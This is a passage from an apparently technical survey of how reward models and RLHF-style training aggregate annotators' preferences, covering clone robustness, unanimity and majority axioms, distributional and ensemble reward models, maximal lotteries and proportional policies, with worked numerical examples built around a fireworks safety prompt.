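| With a copy of c | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

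The copy adds 0.64 to b's total but only 0.45 to a's, so b moves into first place. Copeland's rule doesn't prevent this, because the majorities form a cycle. The three responses tie with one win each until the copy gives b a second win, which puts it first.

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but this leaves most paraphrases in place, so Procaccia and colleagues define a condition for approximate copies. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses scores within δ of each other and changes no existing response's score by more than δ. The condition assumes that the recorded win rates equal the true ones, since extra comparisons can otherwise add real information. Standard training fails this condition, as the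 table shows.

### A weighted loss

Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. The weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. Training then minimises

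−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. The same differentiation as before shows that the method ranks responses by weighted win rate, Σ w(z) P(y, z). It is still a Borda rule, but a wording that appears twenty times no longer counts as twenty opponents.

Suppose the fireworks responses lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to their caution, with F at 0, C at ½ and R at 1. The points closest to R run from ¾ to 1, so R has a weight of ¼. Likewise, C has a weight of ½ and F has ¼. The weighted win rates are about 0.58 for C, 0.51 for F and 0.34 for R. Rewordings of the refusal added at or very near 1 would split the weight of ¼ with R, so the weighted win rates of F and C would barely change.

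Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator gives similar values to responses that are close together. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average score from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The test used simulated annotators and a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in real data. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas real responses often appear in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has enough comparisons.

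The result depends on the chosen measure of similarity. If the measure treats general guidance without figures as almost a refusal and puts C at 0.95 on the line, the weight of R falls to 2.5%, below the 3.2% threshold, and F comes first. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study such weights more generally and set out three axioms: symmetry, continuity and clone-proofness, which requires similar items to share weight. These axioms can guide the choice of weights but take the distances as given.

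Embeddings are a risky source of distances for safety judgements. Two answers to the fireworks prompt can share nearly all their words and differ only in whether they include the ignition figures. An embedding may place them close together, and the proof's assumption that annotators give similar values to nearby answers then fails, because the ignition figures matter most to the safety judgement.

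Annotators don't agree about similarity either. Group A values F and C at 1 and 0.9, and group D values them at 0 and 0.1, so both groups see the two answers as nearly equivalent. Group B values them at 0.1 and 1, so it sees them as very different. A developer who treats F and C as near-duplicates adopts the judgement of groups A and D over that of group B before counting any votes.

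## Unanimity and majority agreement in reward models that generalise

Bradley–Terry training produces the Borda ranking only if the reward model can set each response's score independently. A lookup table could do that, but it could not score the new responses that a policy keeps producing. A real reward model computes every score from the text with one set of parameters, so raising the score of one response changes the scores of others. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, but it also prevents the model from representing some rankings and can lead training to reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

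The three-response example shows how a reward model's features can rule out some rankings. Suppose the model's only input is how cautious a response is, with F at 0, C at ½ and R at 1, and the model multiplies that number by a single weight. A negative weight ranks the responses F, C, R, and a positive weight ranks them R, C, F. No weight puts the cautious answer, C, first, because its reward always lies between the other two. For the 100 annotators, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a weight of about −0.46, which puts the full answer, F, first, whereas training with a separate score for each response puts C first. If a second feature moves C off the straight line between F and R, all six rankings become possible and training puts C first again.

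### The linear model

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind, in a setting they call linear social choice. Each response y has a feature vector x(y), which is a list of d numbers that describe it. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers,

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y),

and the same weights θ apply to every response. This corresponds to one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, treat its internal numbers as fixed features, and train only the weights on top. As Halpern and colleagues point out, many developers train the features as well, so the linear model is a convenient special case.

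A ranking is feasible if some choice of weights produces it without ties. With two features and six responses there are 15 pairs, and each pair divides the possible weights along a straight line through zero, with a different response scoring higher on each side. Fifteen lines create at most 30 regions, so at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings are feasible. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking is feasible, as if each annotator judged responses by their own weights.

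They then apply two axioms to the learned rewards, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if some feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward must produce that ranking. It does not apply when the majority preferences form a cycle or when no weights can reproduce them.

### How training reverses a unanimous preference

The main theorem covers every method that chooses the weights by minimising a total loss

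Σ n(y, z) · ℓ(r(z) − r(y)),

where n(y, z) is the number of annotators who prefer y to z and ℓ is the penalty for a single comparison. Ge and colleagues prove that such a method can fail both axioms if ℓ meets two conditions. Its lowest value must lie below ℓ(0), so that siding with an annotator can cost less than giving both responses the same score. It must also be convex, meaning that the penalty never rises more slowly as the error grows, and either strictly convex or never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry loss qualifies, as do the hinge and exponential losses that other machine-learning methods use. The theorem assumes that the developer has everyone's complete ranking, so collecting more labels doesn't remove the problem.

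The proof uses six responses with two features each. We can read the first feature as operational detail and the second as safety advice, both measured relative to a plain answer c. Sixty annotators value detail and advice equally, so their weights are (1, 1). The other 40 care only about having less detail, so their weights are (−1, 0). The last column gives the rewards that Bradley–Terry training learns.

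| Response | Detail | Advice | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All 100 annotators prefer c′ to c, because it has slightly less detail and slightly more advice. The learned reward puts c above c′, which violates unanimity. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, since the ranking of the 60 is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair. (The published proof gives c′ less advice and then states weights for the majority under which c would beat c′. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that this slip can be corrected, and the numbers in the table avoid it.)

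The cause of the reversal is easier to see without the near-copies a′, b′ and c′. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c. The step from a to b looks the same in these figures as the step from b to c, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.54 for a, 0.27 for b and 0 for c. But a has 2 units of detail and 1 of advice, while b has 1 of each, so b can score half as much as a only if the weight on advice is zero. The trained model therefore rewards detail alone, although the 60 people who like detail care just as much about advice.

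Adding the near-copies changes the weights only slightly, to 0.26 on detail and 0.02 on advice. Each label affects the weights in proportion to the distance between the two feature vectors, and a and c are 100 times as far apart as c and c′. The annotators all agree on how to rank c and c′, but their labels for that pair have too little effect on the weights to matter.

The learned weights equal 0.02 times the majority's weights minus 0.24 times the minority's weights, so training has in effect counted the opinions of the 40 people in the minority against them. In a linear model, if there is any change that all annotators would welcome, the learned reward respects every possible unanimous preference exactly when its weights are a combination of the annotators' weights with no negative coefficients.

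Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the same failure to disagreement keeping the model's weights small. If annotators agreed on everything, training could keep enlarging the weights until it had every comparison right. When they disagree, larger weights increase the loss on judgements that the model contradicts, so the weights stay small. Training then prioritises the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which tend to be those that are frequent or involve very different responses. The paper also shows that a strict limit on the size of the weights can reverse a preference even with a single annotator, and that with several annotators, four responses are enough for the failure to occur.

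### Training on majority preferences alone

Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any sensible loss function. When a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, scaling up its weights moves the loss towards its minimum, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds to the loss.

Unanimity still fails, and changing the loss can't fix this. The second theorem states that every linear rule whose result depends only on which response wins each majority contest violates unanimity for some set of annotators. The proof uses nine responses with four features. Four "plus" responses each have a 1 in one feature and 0 elsewhere, four "minus" responses have −1 instead of 1, and a compromise response has ⅕ in every feature. Each of the five annotators ranks one plus response first, the compromise second, the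 other plus responses next and the minus responses last.

The compromise beats every other response by a majority, but no linear reward can put it first. Its reward is one-fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has exactly that larger reward. Some response must therefore rank above the compromise. If it is a minus response, all five annotators prefer the compromise to it. If it is a plus response, Ge and colleagues give five rankings that produce the same majorities but in which nobody ranks that response first, so again everyone prefers the compromise. A rule that uses only the majorities must treat these rankings the same as the original ones.

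The compromise fails for the same reason as the cautious answer in the one-feature model. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme point of the feature space, so a response that lies strictly between the others can never score above all of them. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the response most people would accept often lies between two extremes.

Counting errors instead of weighing them, as the Kemeny rule does, doesn't solve the problem either. When limited to feasible rankings, the rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and the main theorem doesn't apply to it because its penalty isn't convex. But Ge and colleagues found an example with 20 responses and six annotators in which it reverses a unanimous preference.

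### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. Its name combines Copeland's rule with Pareto optimality, the other name for unanimity. "Leximax" refers to filling the ranking from the top down. The rule works as follows:

1. For each pair of responses, record which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of other responses that it beats.
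3. Start with the highest-scoring response and check whether any weights would rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none would, try the response with the next-highest score, and so on until one passes.
4. Fix that response in first place and fill second place in the same way from those that remain. Continue to the bottom of the ranking.
5. Output weights that produce the finished ranking.

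The rule can always return a ranking if each annotator's own ranking is feasible, because any one of those rankings respects every unanimous preference. In the six-response example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for a down to 1 for c′ and 0 for c. The ranking by these scores is feasible, so the rule returns it and puts c′ above c.

Besides unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, the rule satisfies majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Majority consistency requires that a response ranked first by more than half the annotators come first in the result, as F must in the three-response example. Winner monotonicity requires that the winner stay first if an annotator moves it up their ranking. The rule doesn't satisfy separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators each produce the same collective ranking, their combined data produce it too. In an example from Ge and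 colleagues, a group of five annotators and a group of three both put the same response first, but a different one wins when the groups are merged. A developer who merges data from two countries could therefore get a winner that neither country's data produced.

Each check in step 3 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The task is to find weights that put the preferred response at least 1 point ahead in every required pair. Six responses need at most 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 checks. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses, so 2,000 responses could need about two million.

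The rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, not full rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample, but unanimity is hard to estimate that way because the members of a small sample often agree by chance. In the three-response example, 81% of annotators prefer C to R, so five randomly chosen annotators would all prefer C about 35% of the time. The rule would then treat a preference that 19 people reject as binding. If several such false constraints contradict each other, no weights satisfy them all and the rule returns nothing.

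### The objection that the counterexample is contrived

The reversal in the six-response example depends on c and c′ being almost identical. If the gap in detail grows from 0.01 to more than about 0.04, and the gap in advice stays twice as large, the unanimous pair affects training enough for the reward model to order it correctly. This does not show that the theorem concerns only trivial differences.

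But the learned weights also score responses outside the dataset, where differences can be large. A new answer with one unit less detail than c and two units more safety advice is worth 1 to both groups, so all 100 people would clearly prefer it to c. The model gives it a reward of about −0.21, compared with 0 for c. A linear reward that misorders a small change also misorders every larger change in the same direction.

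Halpern and colleagues accept another version of the objection, that 100 annotators rarely agree on anything. They still consider the axiom worth studying because a method that violates it ignores the strongest signal annotators can give, and because every standard voting rule satisfies it when each response's score can be set freely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters most when developers train on a short list of written principles, with each principle counted as a voter, because two or three principles will often agree. If a method violates the axiom in that setting, a response can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still earn a lower reward.

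### Richer reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that extra capacity isn't enough to solve the problem for two families of models, even though larger models can represent more rankings. The first family is polynomials, which can multiply features together as well as add them. For any fixed maximum degree, there is a set of responses for which training violates both axioms. The second is neural networks with one hidden layer. For every width of at least two units, and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, training can violate unanimity.

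The construction for polynomials shows how this can happen. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators want as much usefulness as possible and the other third want as much caution as possible. In the dataset, each gain in usefulness comes with a loss of about twice as much caution, so the total of the two falls as usefulness rises. A low total therefore predicts the majority's choices well, and the construction places the responses so that the best-fitting polynomial rewards a low total instead of usefulness itself. A response that is slightly better than another on both counts has a higher total, so it gets a lower reward even though every annotator would prefer it.

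In these proofs, the responses are chosen after the model's size is fixed, and their number grows with that size. The construction uses 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2, 112 for degree 10, and about 1.5 million for a network 100 units wide. A network that is large compared with its dataset may therefore avoid this particular failure. If it can give each training response its own score, it comes close to the idealised case and respects unanimous preferences among those responses, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy expect their results to extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models, but haven't proved it.

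Extra capacity has a different effect on majority agreement. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could reach if it knew every win rate. They split the difference into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same features and therefore get the same score, whatever annotators think of them. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as majority cycles. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they also let the model distinguish responses it previously had to score the same, which can expose cycles among them.

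Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, which hides the cycle. With both features, it can distinguish all three, but no scores fit the cycle.

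In this illustration the extra feature does no harm. With or without it, the best model scores all three responses equally, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison. The feature only moves that loss from one part of the formula to the other. More generally, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model can always give them zero weight. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. That pattern probably reflects limited data or imperfect training rather than the cycles alone.

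Richer features can help a reward model satisfy unanimity. If an answer with the ignition figures and one without them have the same features, they get the same score even if every annotator prefers the one without. Richer features remove that failure, although the theorems show that they don't guarantee the right order.

### Better comparison data

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether developers can keep ordinary training and change the data instead. They return to linear rewards and consider the difference between the two feature vectors in each comparison. The direction of that difference determines which response each annotator prefers, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. They prove that training satisfies unanimity if the differences cover every direction equally, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different views. The result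 holds for Bradley–Terry and a broad class of other convex losses, and it covers unseen pairs as well as those in the dataset.

With such even data, an annotator's share of the loss depends only on the size of the learned weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. Suppose the learned weights penalised some change that every annotator would welcome. Turning them towards that change, without altering their size, would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Every annotator's share of the loss would then fall, so the original weights can't have minimised the total loss.

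The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this alone raises the weight on advice from 0.02 to about 1.0, lowers the weight on detail from 0.26 to about 0.1, and puts all the pairs in the majority's order. In general, equal lengths and even directions both matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the directions are even but the lengths vary, and unanimity fails.

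Covering all directions evenly is much harder. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and many directions may not correspond to any pair of texts that a language model would write. Developers could give rare directions more weight or collect more comparisons along them, but Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data that would take.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, though it may not be desirable here. If two camps each have their own weights, the axiom requires the model to adopt the first camp's view completely when that camp's share is 51%, and the second camp's view completely when the first camp's share falls to 49%. A developer may prefer a model somewhere in between.

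### Reducing violations in practice

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes the data as given and asks how far a linear reward must bend to satisfy the axioms. It adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + s(y).

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. A single linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous and majority preference holds by a fixed margin. If the majorities contain a cycle, the method orders responses by how many majority contests they lose and drops the majority preferences that conflict with that order. It never drops a unanimous preference. Unlike Leximax Copeland, the method works even when some annotators' rankings aren't feasible.

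However, the guarantee applies only to scores that include slack, and slack exists only for responses in the dataset. The developer has to score a new response with the weights alone, and minimising slack can produce poor weights. In one example from the paper, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one annotator ranks them third, second, fourth and first respectively. Slack is smallest with a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a positive weight needs more slack but gets only two wrong. The researchers therefore propose a second linear program that also penalises the weights for pairs they fail to order correctly by the required margin.

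They tested both versions on data from a study of democratic deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups, giving 2,000 statements, each described by 768 features. The table gives the share of preferences that the weights alone reversed.

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majority | Time in seconds |
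|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |

Standard training of a linear reward reversed 2.24% of the preferences that all five people shared, which is evidence that reversals don't occur only with contrived data. Most of these reversals were avoidable with the same features. The penalised method cut total violations by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%.

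It is too early to expect similar gains for a safety reward model. The table counts violations on the training comparisons themselves. With 500 groups and six pairs per group, there were at most 3,000 comparisons, and 768 weights are enough to memorise much of a dataset that size. A fair comparison would count reversals on new statements. The data also contain no safety judgements, and agreement among five people is much weaker than agreement among 100.

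The pattern was similar on synthetic data with 50 responses, each with 25 random features, and 11 annotators whose rankings deviated to varying degrees from a common ranking. The penalised method had the fewest violations at every level of disagreement, and its advantage over Bradley–Terry grew as the annotators disagreed more. With six responses and five features, neither slack method had any violations, because a linear reward can usually produce any ranking when the features outnumber or nearly match the responses.

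### A reversed safety judgement in use

When a reward model ranks the full answer above the cautious one, group A at least gets what it wants. Reversing a unanimous judgement gives nobody what they want, so the result isn't a compromise between values, and the developer can't defend it by pointing to the people it helps.

The damage depends on how strongly the policy follows the reward. In the six-response example, c leads c′ by only 0.002. If the starting model gives both the same probability and β is 0.1, the policy chooses each almost exactly half the time. For the new answer with less detail and more safety advice, the gap is 0.21, and under the same conditions, about 89% of the time the policy gives the answer that all 100 people consider worse. Further rounds of training on the policy's own outputs could add more detailed responses to the dataset, but they would correct the weights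 only if annotators also compared responses that differ mainly in safety advice.

Average accuracy can hide rare failures such as this one. To find them, a developer can collect several judgements per pair, select the pairs on which all annotators agreed, and list those that the reward model ranks the other way. The annotators will have shared a mistake on some of these pairs, so a person needs to check them. If the reward is linear, the developer can also fit weights to each group separately and test whether the pooled weights are a combination of the groups' weights with no negative coefficients. In the six-response example, this test would flag the reward model before anyone wrote the answer that it badly misjudges.

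## Reward models and policies that keep the disagreement

Even a reward model that matches every unanimous preference gives each response a single score. A response that everyone finds mediocre can score the same as one that half the annotators love and the other half consider dangerous, so the policy treats the two alike. To preserve the disagreement during training, some proposed designs give each response a range of scores, some train a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do, and others let the policy divide its answers between competing views.

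### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to handle hidden context. Its reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The width of the distribution represents how much a response's value varies between annotators or labelling instructions, not a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons would not shrink it to a point.

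The simpler of their two versions gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The predicted share of annotators who prefer a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training looks for the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards one half, so a response that wins about half its contests against strong and weak opponents alike ends up with a wide spread. The full answer, F, fits this description. It gets 51% against both the cautious answer, C, and the refusal, R, although C beats R by 81% to 19%. The other version puts a probability on each of a fixed list of possible scores, which lets it represent two separate camps.

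The method also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. The measure, r², is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means rather than from the spread of each response's scores. On Anthropic's public data, the mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop revealed the mixture of instructions, although the training data did not identify which instruction each label followed.

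In the same 2023 experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to rank paired responses to jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the mean of the learned distribution put the harmful response first in 31% and 32% of pairs for the two versions, compared with 25% for standard training. Ranking by the 1st percentile reduced this to 20% for the mean-and-variance version and 13% for the other, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by at most two percentage points. The harmful responses tended to have a high mean and a wide spread because the helpfulness labels favoured them and the harmlessness labels did not. Models and attacks have changed a lot since then, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for current failure rates.

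The choice of percentile determines how small a group can be and still have protection. With the annotators' true values, the three-response example gives:

| | F | C | R | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | R |
| 25th percentile | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | C |
| Median | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | F |

A group whose share of the population is larger than the chosen percentile can hold a response's score down to the value the group gives it. Group D, with 19 of the 100 people, can therefore block C at the 10th percentile but not at the 25th. At the 1st percentile, two people in a hundred would be enough. In the experiment, half of the comparisons followed the harmlessness instructions, so the block of objections was much larger than a low percentile requires. A developer with real annotators can't rely on a block that large when choosing the percentile, and the data can't determine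 the choice.

If a developer knew everyone's values and could compare them, ranking by a percentile would treat annotators equally and satisfy unanimity and independence. It would not always choose the Condorcet winner, as the first two rows show. These guarantees may not hold when the spread of values is learned from comparisons. For example, if group A valued R at 0.05 instead of 0.2, every comparison would come out the same, but ranking by the 10th percentile would choose C.

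The assumed shape of the spread matters too. Normal curves with the true means and standard deviations would make C the choice in all three rows of the table, because a bell curve doesn't represent the separate group of 19 people who strongly dislike C. The formula also treats an annotator's values for two responses as unrelated. If everyone finds a clumsier version of C worse by 0.01, all 100 people would prefer the original, but the formula with the true means and standard deviations predicts that only about 51% would. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which their method recovers the true spread.

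### Ensembles that match the split of opinion

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error, ε, as the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

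In the three-response example, an ensemble of three reward models, each with one group's ranking and weighted 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, is perfectly calibrated. An ensemble can also reproduce a majority cycle, which no single set of scores can do. For the earlier cycle, three equally weighted reward models, one for each annotator, match every majority exactly.

The method doesn't need to know who made each judgement, or to sort annotators into groups beforehand. The price is that quite different populations can produce the same comparisons:

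| Ranking | The 100 annotators | A different population |
|---|---|---|
| F, C, R | 51 | 32 |
| F, R, C | 0 | 19 |
| C, R, F | 30 | 49 |
| R, C, F | 19 | 0 |

In both populations, 51% prefer F to C, 51% prefer F to R and 81% prefer C to R. An ensemble built on the right-hand column is perfectly calibrated for the original 100 annotators, but none of its reward models ranks the refusal first, so group D is not represented. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how often people would choose each response from a larger set, and that developers would have to collect rankings or best-of-several choices to find out.

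An ensemble can be fairly small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the ensemble's split on any pair would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward models has a mean squared error of at most ε. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 reward models are enough, however many annotators or prompts there are. Reducing the typical error to 5 points requires 100 models.

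Finding a perfect ensemble is much harder than proving that one exists. Halpern and colleagues show that even with a single prompt and exact win rates, no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large sets of responses, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (that P differs from NP) is false. They therefore train one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, without reducing it to the majority's choice.
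2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the observed share for each pair.
3. Train another reward model on what remains, so that it concentrates on the pairs with the largest errors.
4. Adjust all the weights and return to step 2.

They tested this with a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on four public datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single reward model that always sides with one response could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six reward models. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another. None of the four is a safety dataset, and in one the judgements came from other models rather than people.

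The comparison with a single reward model is also less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that the single model predicts 100% support for whichever response it prefers. In the three-response example, such a model has an average squared error of at least 0.172. A model trained with standard Bradley–Terry predicts percentages instead. In the example these are about 11 points off on every pair, an average squared error of only 0.012. A fair test of calibration would include those percentages. The ensemble adds a set of consistent viewpoints, each of which can train its own policy.

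One of those viewpoints might be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers without losing much calibration. An outlier here is a reward model that disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator far more often than the best single reward model does. Suppose the typical calibration error is 1 percentage point and the best reward model disagrees with annotators on 5% of pairs. Then, under one setting of the theorem, reward models that disagree on more than 67% of pairs have at most a tenth of the total weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most 11 percentage points.

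The theorem is of little use when people are deeply divided. In the three-response example, the best reward model already disagrees with annotators 39% of the time, so the threshold would be at least 78%, and even group D's reward model, at 61%, falls below it. The disagreement score also can't distinguish a reckless view from an unusually cautious one. A developer who removes outliers to exclude people who would allow anything may remove the few who noticed a danger.

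A developer can show answers from all the resulting policies, merge these answers into one statement, let the user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Wu and Bodhwani treat these as separate aims that need separate evidence on whether the answers cover the views people hold, whether the model is faithful to the view a user asked for, and whether each view appears in its answers as often as it does in the population.

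All of these uses work badly for the fireworks prompt. If the system shows every answer, everyone gets the ignition figures. If users choose, somebody planning an attack can choose group A's policy. If the system draws an answer at random, it gives out the figures about half the time.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Most classical axioms concern a winner or a ranking, but a language model produces a distribution of responses, so Xiao and colleagues propose three axioms for distributions. Two of them, preference matching and preference equivalence, require the policy to preserve the ratios in people's preferences where possible, as in the earlier case of a 60% majority that gets its response in 60% of answers. The third, group preference matching, adds fairness between subgroups when no set of scores fits the data. Xiao and colleagues find that standard training satisfies the first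 two axioms but not the third.

No scores fit the three-response example. If β is 1 and the starting model gives each response the same probability, standard training produces F in 32% of answers, C in 48% and R in 20%. Group A, with 51% of the annotators, gets its favourite less than a third of the time.

Maximal lotteries start from the pairwise majorities instead. Let M(y, z) be the margin between two responses, meaning the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p for which

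Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z.

In other words, no alternative beats the lottery on average. At least one such lottery always exists, and there is normally only one.

In Mishra's example of a majority cycle, output 1 beats output 2 by a margin of 0.10, output 2 beats output 3 by 0.50, and output 3 beats output 1 by 0.40. The maximal lottery for a three-way cycle gives each output a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so here it picks output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% and output 3 10%. Its average margin against output 3, for instance, is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0. The lottery's probabilities are not close to the outputs' shares of first choices, which are 30%, 45% and 25%.

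Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. It looks for the policy π whose worst result is best when another policy π′ can be anything:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Nobody can list every possible response, so training approaches this point by having a policy compete against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, for one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

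Both methods always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and neither gives any probability to a response when everyone prefers some other response to it. Exact copies don't change how much probability the different answers receive, which is an advantage over standard training. Near-copies can change it, however, even if they are as close as anyone likes. Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, because a response can lose probability when annotators move it up their rankings. (They have the best possible worst-case welfare guarantee under some conditions, a separate reason to use them.)

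The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model changes the result in the three-response example. Without the penalty, the policy always gives F. If the starting model gives all three responses equal probability, a policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives F about 42% of the time, C 49% and R 8%, while one trained with a weight of 0.01 gives F 73% and C 27%. The annotators' judgements are the same in each case, so the moderation comes from the starting model.

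### Proportional policies from comparisons alone

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a maximal lottery always gives that response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that such a policy is biased towards the majority and can flip when a few people change their minds. They look for a method that meets four axioms:

- Monotonicity: a response never loses probability when annotators rank it higher.
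- Unanimity: the policy favours a response that everyone prefers.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of annotators who rank it first. If α is 1, the policy is exactly proportional.
- Population-bounded manipulability: whatever a group's members report, their favourite's probability stays below a limit that rises with the group's share of the population and reaches 100% only if the group is everyone.

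Random dictatorship, the lottery over annotators, meets all four axioms, the last two in their strongest form. But it requires people's first choices. The two populations in the earlier table produce identical comparisons, although 19% of one and nobody in the other rank the refusal first, so no method that uses only comparisons can give both the right probabilities.

Kim and colleagues get round this by working out how large each group could be. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in each comparison, so the group can't be larger than the response's lowest win rate, u. In the example:

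| | Lowest win rate u | True share of first choices | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.51 | 51% | 43% |
| C | 0.49 | 30% | 41% |
| R | 0.19 | 19% | 16% |

Their policy gives each response a probability of u divided by the sum of the u's, here 1.19. Every group's favourite therefore gets at least 1/1.19, or 84%, of its group's true share. A developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. The rule also satisfies unanimity, because a response that everyone ranks below some other response has a lowest win rate of 0 and so gets a probability of 0.

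The table below, which follows the comparison in the paper, shows how the rule differs from the alternatives:

| Rule | Monotonicity | Unanimity | Proportional | Bounded manipulation | Needs only comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

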